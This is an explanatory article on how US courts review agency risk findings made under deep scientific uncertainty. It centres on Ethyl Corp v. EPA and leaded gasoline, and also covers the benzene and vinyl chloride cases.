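# Judicial Review of Agency Risk Findings Made Under Deep Uncertainty

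## How US courts review an agency's finding of risk

In judicial review of agency action, federal judges decide whether a US government agency has acted lawfully. Congress seldom bans a dangerous product itself. More often it passes a statute that lets an agency regulate a class of things, such as fuel additives or workplace chemicals, only if the agency first concludes that they pose a danger. That formal conclusion is called a risk finding. Opponents, typically the companies that will have to pay, can ask a court to throw out the finding. If the court does, any rule that depends on the finding usually becomes invalid too.

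The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) is the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Many other statutes change parts of it for a particular agency or subject.

### From proposal to final rule

An agency ordinarily starts making a rule by publishing a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text) then requires the agency to let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider what they send, and publish a final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. An agency can skip these steps if it has good cause to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The final rule cannot differ so much from the proposal that the people affected never had a fair chance to comment.

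The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1973 limits on lead in gasoline show how long rulemaking can take. The D.C. Circuit recounted the history in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), which upheld the limits. EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering controls. A year later it published a proposal and a staff paper on the health hazards of lead, took comments for 90 days and then for another 30, and held hearings in Washington, Dallas and Los Angeles. After reading the comments, EPA came to think it was "virtually impossible" to identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health. In January 1973 it therefore proposed the rule again, this time based on how much airborne lead adds to people's total intake from all sources, and took comments for another 60 days. It issued the final rule that November, a month after a court had ordered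 it to reach a decision, along with a third health paper that reviewed the studies on both sides. The rule cut lead in steps over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

A court normally reviews only the administrative record, which consists of the studies, comments and explanations accumulated while the agency was making its decision. It also judges the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend a weak finding with new arguments in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a failure to answer significant comments can be enough to invalidate a rule. In 2024, the Supreme Court put an EPA air-pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably not addressed one such comment adequately. Withholding evidence from public comment can also invalidate a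 rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated a 2024 Department of Transportation rule after the department conceded that it had never opened to comment a study "critical to the Rule's issuance".

### Who may sue, and when

Anyone who challenges a rule in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own, actual or imminent, that the agency's action caused and a ruling would probably remedy. Courts derive this requirement from the Constitution, which limits them to real disputes. The refiners and additive makers who attacked the lead rule easily met the requirement because the rule shrank their market. Someone who thinks an agency has done too little about a hazard often has more trouble. The Congressional Research Service notes that standing often blocks people who sue in the public interest without a concrete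 injury of their own. A danger that may never materialize is also hard to plead as an injury.

The agency must also have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. A press release about a hazard generally does not qualify, and advice to the President may not either. Challengers have six years to sue by default. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Corner Post*, that period has run from the date the rule injured the challenger, not the date the agency issued it, so a company founded years later may still be in time. Many statutes set their own deadlines instead. Some also send challenges straight to a court of appeals, which then has exclusive jurisdiction, as the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, explains in *Judicial Review of Agency Action*. The lead case took that route under the Clean Air Act.

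### Law, fact and policy

Section 706 of the APA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, sets out what a court may check. A court must "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or skips a required procedure. If the agency had to decide on the record of a formal hearing, the court must also set aside action that lacks substantial evidence. In rare cases, the court tries the facts itself and must set aside action that those facts do not support. The court must also take "due account" of whether an error did any harm.

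Most disputes over risk findings are about what the statute means, what the facts are, or what policy to choose in light of them. How free judges are to disagree with the agency depends on which of these is in dispute.

Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's reading counts only as far as it persuades them. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In the same opinion, the Court noted that section 706 makes review of fact-finding and policymaking deferential.

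Some statutes require an agency's factual findings to be supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. Where no such provision applies, courts review facts found in an ordinary rulemaking under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, as they do policy choices. That test asks whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said that an agency usually fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. In practice, how closely judges examine agency decisions varies considerably.

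In the sentence "lead in gasoline endangers public health", the meaning of "endangers" is a question of law. In the lead case, the companies argued that the word required proof of actual harm, while EPA read it as "a significant risk of harm", and toxicology could not settle which reading was right. The two sides also disagreed about whether the law required lead from gasoline to be dangerous on its own, as the companies argued, or let EPA count it on top of the lead that people already get from food and old paint. The court agreed with EPA on both points, treating the law as a precautionary statute, one that allows action before anyone has proved harm.

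Other parts of the sentence are questions of fact. Nobody seriously disputed that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. Clinical symptoms of poisoning appeared at 80 to 100 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and sometimes at 50 to 60. The average adult absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms a day from food alone. The factual question the companies contested most fiercely was how much of the lead in the air ended up in people's bodies. This was hard to determine because lead in the bloodstream carries no trace of where it came from.

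Even if both sides had agreed on every measurement and on "significant risk of harm" as the legal standard, they could still have disagreed about whether a given rise in the blood lead of city children was significant, or about whether to act on conflicting studies or wait for better ones. These are matters of judgment, as is the choice of remedy, which in this case was a reduction over five years rather than an immediate ban.

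Questions of law and fact are not always easy to separate. "Significant" was EPA's gloss on a legal term, but applying it requires weighing evidence. In the 1940s, the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies when applying a statutory word was bound up with their fact-finding, for example on whether newsboys were "employees", and sometimes it did not. Congress can also leave part of the question to an agency by letting it do what is "appropriate". Judges then set the outer limits of the agency's power and decide whether it acted reasonably within them. Still, the distinction holds in ordinary cases. Jaffe (2025), in *Does Loper-Bright Mean The End Of Deference To Agency Expertise?*, observes that people constantly argue over the science behind national air-quality standards even when the statute's wording is unambiguous.

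Scientific uncertainty shifts the balance among the three. In the lead case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a decision on the "frontiers of scientific knowledge" has to rest more on policy judgment and less on purely factual analysis.

### What happens when the agency loses

The usual remedy is vacatur, which on the traditional view strips the agency's action of all legal effect (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It applies to the rule itself, unlike an injunction, which is an order to officials. The court will normally also remand the matter, sending it back to the agency for a new decision or a better explanation. Neither step means that the court has found the substance safe, and the agency may make the same finding again with stronger reasons.

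Sometimes a court remands without vacating, which leaves the flawed rule in force while the agency repairs it. To decide whether to do this, judges use the test from *Allied-Signal*, a 1993 D.C. Circuit case. They weigh how serious the rule's defects are, especially how much doubt the defects cast on whether the agency chose correctly, against the disruption that vacating the rule in the interim would cause. Slottje's Yale Law Journal essay on environmental cases found that courts apply the test differently. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a legal blog, describes a recent tax case in which a federal trial court in Washington treated officials' failure to fully consider the relevant interests and alternatives as a serious defect and vacated their notice.

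Vacating a safety rule can leave people exposed to danger while the agency rewrites its reasons. In a case about a Transportation Security Administration rule, the D.C. Circuit cited the security risks of having no rule and withheld its order until the agency either adopted a new rule or told the court that none was needed, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Leaving a rule in effect during review can also cause harm, and section 705 of the APA allows a court to postpone a rule before deciding the case if that is necessary to prevent irreparable injury.

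The Supreme Court did not decide in *United States v. Texas* whether the APA authorizes vacatur, and the question is still open. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court restricted nationwide injunctions in terms that cast some doubt on any order blocking a policy for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* discusses the dispute. Lower courts have continued to vacate rules.

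### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where the odds are measurable and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not, though the two words are more or less interchangeable in everyday speech. One of his examples of measurable odds is the bursting of champagne bottles. Nobody can predict which bottles will burst, but the proportion is practically constant in any producer's cellar, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labor or glass.

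A plain lack of data is different from deep uncertainty. Knight imagines a person who does not know how many red and black balls are in an urn. The person understands how the urn works and could find the missing number by counting the balls. A regulator is in much the same position with a chemical that nobody has yet put through a standard test that all the experts accept.

Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use the term "deep uncertainty" for uncertainties that probabilities cannot handle, either because the structure of the right model is unknown or because experts cannot agree on the probabilities. They credit the phrase to a 2003 work by Lempert and colleagues. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes, but in a legal setting that disagreement belongs to the choice of policy, not the finding of risk. A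 risk finding is therefore deeply uncertain when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the harm or the probabilities to put into it.

Long-range climate projections are a standard example of deep uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how particular regions will respond to warming and about whether to assign probabilities to future emissions at all. Some think the science cannot support such probabilities. Others reply that without them, non-experts will invent worse ones.

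Knight explained that odds can't be measured when a situation is "in a high degree unique", because there is no group of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. He noticed that people facing a one-off decision still express their opinion as so many chances in so many trials, and feel about it as they would about any other odds. An agency can likewise assign a 3 percent chance to an event with no precedent. The figure will look just like the champagne maker's breakage rate, but it reflects only how confident the agency's experts feel.

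Deep uncertainty makes review difficult because the court has no count to consult and perhaps no study worth waiting for. A judge could check an agency's estimate of bursting bottles against the count, or ask why an agency estimating the contents of an urn had not drawn more balls before deciding. Without these checks, section 706 still requires the court to decide whether the agency was arbitrary, and *State Farm* still requires a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made. Judges can read the same record and disagree. In the case on leaded gasoline, which was less uncertain than many, they had to decide whether EPA's finding was reasonable before anyone could say whether it was right. A panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside over one dissent, and the full court then upheld it by five votes to four.

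## The precautionary reading of "endanger" in Ethyl Corp v. EPA

Section 211 of the Clean Air Act, as enacted in 1970, let EPA control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emission products "will endanger the public health or welfare". In March 1976 the full D.C. Circuit wrote about 200 pages, not counting appendices, on those words and on EPA's evidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the opinion for the five judges who upheld EPA's rule on leaded gasoline. Arguments about when a US agency may act on an unproved danger still usually start from his opinion.

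### The evidence EPA had

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 because it prevents engine knock, which allows more efficient engines. EPA's rule reduced the lead allowed in gasoline in phases, starting with an average of 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975. To justify the rule, EPA had to link lead in exhaust to lead in people's blood, and lead in their blood to illness.

EPA used 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, half the level the US Public Health Service treated as unequivocal poisoning. EPA conceded that 40 micrograms was no sharp line between health and disease. Its staff had only tentatively linked levels of 40 to 60 micrograms with "subclinical changes", meaning effects in the body without symptoms.

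EPA then estimated how much lead in the air would bring someone's blood lead level to 40, a calculation the D.C. Circuit included in an appendix. In an earlier experiment, a man had reached that level by swallowing 600 micrograms of lead a day and absorbing about a tenth of it, or 60 micrograms. An ordinary diet supplied 20 to 30 of those 60 micrograms, so the air would have to supply 30 to 40. Someone who breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day, at 5 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, and absorbs 30 percent of that lead gets 20 × 5 × 0.30 = 30 micrograms a day from the air. Parts of several large cities had that much lead in the air. A person there who absorbed another 30 micrograms a day from food would reach 40 within a year.

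Two small experiments supported the arithmetic. In Albany, volunteer prisoners spent 23 hours a day in a chamber with about twice as much lead in the air as the most polluted urban areas. Their average blood lead level rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks, while the level in a control group on the same diet hardly changed. In the other experiment, researchers fed a man traceable isotopes of lead for 160 days to distinguish the lead he ate from the lead he breathed. With 2 micrograms per cubic meter in the air, breathing accounted for 28 percent of the lead in his blood, compared with 29 percent in EPA's calculation. The match is impressive, but it rests on data from one man and preliminary results from a second.

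Population surveys were harder to interpret. The Seven Cities Study found no significant correlation between lead in a city's air and lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less in their blood. Within each metropolitan area, though, city dwellers consistently had higher levels than suburbanites. A study of women living near a major highway found an average blood lead level of 23.1 in those less than 4 meters from the road, and about 17.5 in those 38 and 122 meters away. The same research found no real difference in a second neighborhood between women living 33.5 and 457 meters away. EPA thought the two results were consistent because most of the drop in airborne lead occurred within the first 30 meters or so.

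The record was weakest on how many people were in danger. Only three of the 1,935 people tested in the Seven Cities Study had blood lead levels as high as 40. EPA relied instead on groups who worked around exhaust fumes, such as police officers, parking attendants and service station workers. Many children did have high lead levels, including perhaps a quarter of preschoolers in substandard housing, but everyone agreed that old paint was the main cause of outright poisoning. EPA's theory was that lead from exhaust settled into street dust, which toddlers then swallowed. It called this a hypothesis and admitted that no single study had tested the whole sequence.

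### The panel strikes the rule down

In December 1974, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one against EPA. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for the majority, gave two independent reasons. First, he held that EPA had misread the statute, which in his view required proof that exhaust adds a "measurable increment" of lead to the body and that this increment causes a significant health hazard. Second, he held that even on EPA's reading, the agency had made a clear error of judgment about the evidence.

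According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975), the panel faulted each of the main studies. It dismissed the highway study as "purely a statistical correlation". Wright, dissenting, replied that the tobacco industry had for years dismissed the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the same way. In March 1975 the full court voted six to three to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's judgment.

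### From "endanger" to a power to assess risk

Wright began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger." A hurricane endangers a town even if the town escapes unscathed. Danger therefore does not require injury, and a law that allows regulation of a danger must allow it before the injury occurs. This reasoning defeats the companies' claim that EPA had to prove actual harm, but it doesn't establish how likely the harm must be. On that question, Webster's supported the companies' position because it defined "endanger" in terms of "probable" harm.

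Wright then compared section 211 with two other parts of the Act. Section 108 told EPA to list any pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health, which Wright read as requiring actual harm. He thought this stricter test made sense because listing a pollutant triggers national air standards and mandatory state plans, with health taking precedence over cost. Congress had chosen a different word in section 211, so it presumably wanted a different test. Section 202, on car emissions, covered pollutants "likely" to contribute to air pollution "which endangers" health. The companies argued that the word "likely" made section 202 more lenient than section 211. Wright answered that "likely" described the link between emissions and pollution, and that the link between pollution and health had to meet the same standard of danger in both sections.

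Wright's contrast with section 108 was less secure than he suggested. In the same month, a federal trial court in New York ruled that EPA had already determined that lead "has an adverse effect" and therefore had to list it. The Environmental Law Reporter saw a tension between that ruling and *Ethyl*, where the record supported only a significant risk of harm. Either EPA had stronger evidence of harm than Wright acknowledged, or section 108 required less than he thought.

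Ethyl Corporation argued in the alternative that even if a threat was enough, the harm had to be probable. Wright rejected any fixed probability threshold. He wrote that danger is made up of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", so either a lesser risk of a greater harm or a greater risk of a lesser harm can qualify.

His main authority was the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Reserve Mining processed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at a plant that produced 12 percent of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*. It dumped its waste into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and nearby towns. The Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company* records that people at first thought the waste no more harmful than sand, but it contained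 fibers like those in asbestos.

Workers who inhaled asbestos had higher rates of cancer, including cancers of the stomach and gut. It was much less clear whether drinking the fibers could cause cancer. A court-sponsored study found no fibers in long-time residents who drank the water, and animal experiments were ambiguous about whether fibers pass from the stomach into the body. One unconfirmed theory was that the workers' gut cancers came from fibers they had inhaled and then swallowed. The Eighth Circuit nevertheless held, based on "an acceptable but unproved medical theory", that Reserve was "endangering the health or welfare of persons" under the federal water pollution law.

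The weak evidence did affect the remedy. Because the danger was neither imminent nor certain, the court gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its dumping to land rather than closing the plant. A later ruling, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), required Reserve to stop the discharges in July 1977 unless the parties resolved their dispute over a disposal site. Wright saw the same restraint in EPA's decision to reduce lead in steps rather than ban it.

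*Reserve Mining* was only partly independent support for Wright's position, because the Eighth Circuit had borrowed much of its reading of "endangering" from his dissent at the panel stage of *Ethyl*. The case was mainly useful to him as a comparison. If a tenable hypothesis about cancer could justify an order against Reserve, EPA's larger body of evidence on lead looked strong.

### Probability times severity

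Multiplying the chance of harm by its size shows what Wright's idea of danger does. The additives and numbers below are invented.

| Additive | Chance that it causes harm | Serious poisonings if it does | Chance × poisonings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 200 | 120 |
| B | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| C | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| D | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 20 |

If the law required probable harm, EPA could regulate only A, even though B has the larger expected toll. On Wright's approach, B may also be a danger, while C probably isn't. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Read literally, that means the expected toll in the last column has to reach a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 50 poisonings, EPA could act on a harm of 200 poisonings once its chance reached 25 percent, and on a harm of 20,000 at 0.25 percent.

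The court adopted no such formula. It set no threshold and said that each case would depend on its facts. It declined to decide whether cancer is worse than lead poisoning, calling that comparison a "bizarre exercise in balancing horrors". It also had no probability to multiply, because EPA had called the risk from lead "significant" without giving a figure.

Additive D is the awkward case because its expected toll, ten times that of C, comes from a tiny chance of an enormous harm. Wright warned in a footnote that the principle has reasonable limits, and cited an earlier case about the most severe class of nuclear reactor accident. The D.C. Circuit had thought such an accident so improbable that the Atomic Energy Commission could give it only minimal attention in an environmental review. The same footnote adds that even a certain harm may be too trivial to regulate.

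### What EPA could infer, and from what

Wright reasoned that a power to act on significant risks has to include a power to decide which risks are significant, and that facts alone can't settle that question. EPA could therefore draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", as well as from trends, theoretical projections from imperfect data, and preliminary results not yet established as fact. But it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had to consider the available facts and justify its conclusions rationally. Judges Bazelon and Leventhal, both in the majority, disagreed over how closely judges should check the science behind those conclusions.

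The drafting history gave him some support. The House had passed a bill requiring "specific findings derived from relevant medical and scientific evidence", but the final law required EPA only to consider such evidence. A neighboring clause, on additives that damage emission-control devices, still required findings, which suggested that Congress had deliberately dropped the requirement for health dangers. But the legislators who made the change did not explain it, so this is an inference from the wording.

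Wright used a hypothetical to answer the companies' claim that exhaust lead had to be dangerous "in and of itself." Suppose that lead from the air alone would produce a blood level of 30, which is not dangerous, and that diet adds another 30. The total is 60, which he called a definite threat to health, though neither source would be dangerous alone. He compared the companies' approach to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill swallowed by someone attempting suicide. On their reading, no agency could ever regulate either source of lead.

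Wright's addition is logically sound, but his numbers overstate EPA's case. In his example, air supplies half the lead in the blood, but in the isotope experiment it supplied 28 percent. If diet alone produces a blood lead level of 30 and accounts for the remaining 72 percent, the total is about 42, just over EPA's warning level and well short of the 60 in Wright's example. The reasoning also needs a lower limit, since any trace of lead adds to the total. Wright supplied one by requiring that emissions "significantly increase" people's total exposure.

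### The dissents

By the time of the rehearing, Wilkey had moved somewhat from his panel opinion. In his dissent in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which two other judges joined, he accepted EPA's phrase "significant risk of harm" and treated the dispute over the legal standard as largely semantic. He also agreed that EPA could consider other sources of lead, but he still demanded evidence for every step from the gas tank to the bloodstream.

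He thought risk should not be separated from fact. Professional gamblers, he observed, base their risk assessments on facts. Americans had been burning leaded gasoline for fifty years, so if the exhaust threatened their health, the best proof would be harm that had already happened. He thought that letting EPA find potential harm without such proof would allow "the wildest speculation".

Wright replied that emissions had been at their current level for 15 to 20 years at most, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed some of the lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They couldn't easily isolate one source of lead among several, and they couldn't ethically poison volunteers to test its effects. These obstacles explain why proof was missing, but they would have existed even if the exhaust were harmless, so EPA's case still depended on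 what its studies showed.

Wilkey's most damaging criticism was that EPA treated diet inconsistently. EPA discounted a comparison between New York and Philadelphia because the study had not controlled for diet, but then relied on comparisons between cities and their suburbs that had not controlled for it either. Wilkey could not see why diet should matter between two cities but not between Harlem and Scarsdale, a rich suburb. The majority answered that diets are roughly comparable within one metropolitan area, but this was an assumption.

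The Environmental Law Reporter defended EPA by arguing that, with so many influences at work, surveys are more likely to miss a real effect than to find a false one. That is a fair point about influences that only add noise to the data, but it is less persuasive about those that vary with where people live. If city dwellers ate more lead or had more old paint around them, their blood lead levels would be higher regardless of car exhaust. EPA had stronger evidence in the chamber and isotope experiments, which dealt with diet directly, and in the highway study, which compared women in a single neighborhood. These studies involved few people, but they addressed the link that Wilkey said was missing.

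The studies of heavily exposed workers did not show how many Americans had dangerous lead levels. Wilkey complained that EPA had never explained why it set aside the Seven Cities count of three people in 1,935. The majority supplied a reason for the agency, which was that heavily exposed workers give early warning of what may later happen to everyone else. This is sensible, but according to Wilkey it appears nowhere in EPA's health paper. Courts are supposed to judge an agency on its own reasons, and the majority did not really answer that objection.

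Like Wilkey, the White House science office, the Interior and Commerce departments, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) had all criticized EPA's health case. An assistant secretary at HEW wrote that EPA had made its decision on other grounds and was now asking whether a health hazard "could be invoked" to speed it up. EPA responded with a third health paper, which used several studies that arrived after the last formal comment period had closed, some only weeks before the final rule.

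The majority replied that EPA had placed the new studies in a public file and circulated a draft of the paper. Wilkey thought the agency still needed to tell people which documents in the file it meant to rely on. He found only one substantive critique of the draft, from one of the companies, and none from the agencies that had been so hostile before. The Environmental Law Reporter doubted that this made much difference to the companies, since the new studies were open to the same objections as the old ones.

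Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented separately, took a middle position. He agreed that section 211 was strongly precautionary, but he wanted "some showing of an actual danger now or in the future" with a demonstrable basis in fact. He objected to a passage in which Wright asked how else regulators could act with "only a slight or nonexistent data base". EPA had a record of more than 10,000 pages, so the court did not need to address acting without data. MacKinnon blamed much of the trouble on the court's own 30-day deadline. He would have sent the rule back for more comment, and thought EPA might well be able to justify it.

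His version is easier to defend than Wilkey's, and in practice it may not be far from Wright's. Wright also required a rational basis in the evidence, and the passage that alarmed MacKinnon describes the difficulties regulators face more than it states a legal test. The two judges disagreed about whether this record was good enough. The majority acknowledged that it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on the same evidence.

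### The 1977 amendments and the later evidence

The Supreme Court declined to hear Ethyl's appeal, and Congress rewrote the statute in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977. Under the new wording, EPA may regulate a fuel additive if, in the Administrator's judgment, it contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The House committee report endorsed Wright's opinion and said the new wording was meant to emphasize the Act's precautionary nature. It also asked EPA to consider the cumulative effect of all sources of a pollutant.

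Congress put the same phrase into sections 108 and 202, which removed the contrast with "adverse effect" on which Wright had relied. One of Wilkey's better textual arguments, that the old section 211 lacked the words "in his judgment" found in its neighbors, also no longer applies. Under the present text, EPA's authority to act before harm occurs does not depend on a close reading of "will endanger". Wright had called EPA's interpretation correct, and said he would have owed it deference even if he had not fully agreed. The distinction between agreeing with an agency's interpretation and deferring to it matters more since *Loper Bright*.

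Later research also supported EPA. The federal government's national health survey found that average blood lead fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, in parallel with the amount of lead used in gasoline. Other studies linked lead to lower intelligence scores in children without symptoms of poisoning. The Centers for Disease Control lowered its guideline for children's blood lead to 10 in 1991 and to 3.5 in 2021, far below the 40 that EPA had defended as prudent.

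The D.C. Circuit reviewed limits on lead in gasoline again in 1983, in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The three-judge panel considered the health evidence strong enough to justify a total ban. Wilkey was on the panel and did not dissent. In 1985 EPA cut the limit to 0.10 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline, and leaded fuel for ordinary road vehicles became illegal in 1996.

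EPA turned out to be right about lead, but that doesn't prove the court was right to uphold the rule in 1976. The judges had only the 1973 record, and Wilkey would have let EPA try again with better evidence. Some of the best evidence, though, came from watching blood lead fall as lead came out of gasoline, partly because of EPA's limits and partly because new cars needed unleaded fuel. Regulators could not have waited for that kind of evidence before reducing lead, because only a reduction could produce it.

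## How likely and how serious a risk must be before an agency may act

Under Wright's reading of "endanger", EPA could act on a small chance of a grave harm. Other statutes are worded differently, and some don't let the severity of a harm make up for its low probability. Workplace safety law requires a "significant risk", a phrase the Supreme Court supplied. Pesticide law requires an "unreasonable risk" and, for emergency action, an "imminent hazard". Under the Endangered Species Act, the test is whether harm is "likely". The Clean Air Act's "ample margin of safety" instead governs how strict a limit must be once EPA has classed a pollutant as hazardous.

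### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene is a liquid used to make solvents, detergents and pesticides, and years of breathing it at high concentrations can cause leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm) in 1971 and cut the limit to 1 ppm in 1978. OSHA estimated that the new limit would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers, and that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that.

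OSHA had ample evidence that benzene was harmful well above 10 ppm, but very little evidence of harm at or below that level. A federal study of two Ohio factories found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia, but the report to OSHA had wrongly suggested that exposures there were generally below 15 ppm. The remaining evidence of harm at low exposures was a Dow Chemical study, which found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be normal. Those three workers had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm at Dow. But they had probably been exposed to other carcinogens in other jobs, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposures.

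Where evidence was missing, OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise. It read its statute as then requiring the lowest feasible limit. On this reasoning, OSHA did not need evidence of a leukemia risk at 10 ppm.

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, the leading opinion on the winning side when no opinion has a majority. The Act defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm, and that a lower limit would reduce that risk, before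 it considered what was feasible.

Justice Stevens also worried about the consequences of OSHA's theory. A federal research institute had listed 2,415 potential occupational carcinogens, and under that theory OSHA could have forced exposure to each one down to the lowest level industry could survive. Stevens would not assume that Congress had granted such "unprecedented power over American industry" without a clear mandate. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the key sentence of the Act was an unconstitutional delegation, so only four justices endorsed the significant-risk requirement. OSHA has followed it anyway. In 1985 the agency found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower dust limits in the cottonseed industry, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

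Justice Stevens did not set a numerical threshold for significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer after a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

The risks in these examples are closer than they look, because the first is for a single drink and the second is for repeated exposure. Someone who takes five drinks of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At a risk of one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000. If 200 million people drank at that rate, an average of one would die each day.

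The same conversion would have helped OSHA. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is close to Stevens's second example. OSHA could have accepted the estimate and called the risk significant. Instead, it rejected the estimate and insisted that it had to choose the most protective limit because there was no safe level. The rule was invalid because OSHA had not made the required finding, and the Court gave no opinion on what findings the evidence might have supported.

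In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presents a significant risk. Under this standard, a worker's chance of developing leukemia can be one in a thousand, so long as the agency is more than 50 percent confident that the risk is that large.

Stevens did not require OSHA to show scientific certainty or calculate an exact probability of harm. The agency could use "conservative assumptions" that risked too much protection rather than too little, if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. OSHA had estimated risks before, including more than 200 excess deaths a year among 21,000 coke-oven workers. Stevens also agreed that calling a given level of risk "significant" is largely a policy choice.

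Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, thought the plurality had invented the requirement. Another section of the Act required OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", and he objected to letting a general definition override it. He also thought OSHA could not get the missing evidence. Leukemia can take more than 20 years to appear, employers had not kept adequate exposure records, and exposures near 10 ppm were recent. In his view, requiring numbers would either paralyze OSHA or make it "deceive the public" with figures built on arbitrary assumptions, and workers would bear the risk in the meantime.

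Marshall had the stronger textual argument, since Congress routinely puts "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into statutes and nobody had discussed the phrase in the debates he reviewed. Stevens's best reply was that OSHA had rejected the industry estimate partly because it thought only absolute safety was enough, so it could hardly claim that it had tried to measure the risk and failed. Marshall noted that OSHA could issue the same rule again if the Court would accept a very rough estimate based on conservative assumptions.

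In the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether a rule's benefits must justify its costs. It took up that question a year later in a case on cotton dust, and upheld standards that OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits.

### What "safe" means when no dose is known to be safe

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, is a strong carcinogen. The Clean Air Act at the time required EPA to limit such pollutants to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This standard was hard to apply to vinyl chloride because the gas has no known safe dose from which to measure a margin.

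In 1976 EPA avoided the problem by requiring the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 percent. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, so the controls would leave at most about one a year. EPA never said whether that was safe. In 1985 it withdrew a stricter proposal, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the only lawful limit for a pollutant with no known safe dose was zero.

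In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bork (1987), writing for the full D.C. Circuit, rejected both positions. By EPA's account, requiring zero emissions of every such pollutant would end steelmaking, oil refining, and coal and nuclear power. Bork did not believe Congress had intended that when no member had mentioned it. EPA's approach, however, was too permissive. Its lawyer conceded that if a pollutant was known to do harm at 100 ppm, EPA could set the limit at 99 ppm if a lower limit cost too much.

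Bork required EPA to set the limit in two steps. EPA must first decide what level is safe, meaning that the risk is acceptable, based only on health and not on cost. If no level is acceptable, the limit is zero. EPA may then set a lower limit to account for scientific uncertainty, and at this step it may consider cost and feasibility. Bork allowed costs at the second step partly because of *Chevron* deference, which courts no longer give.

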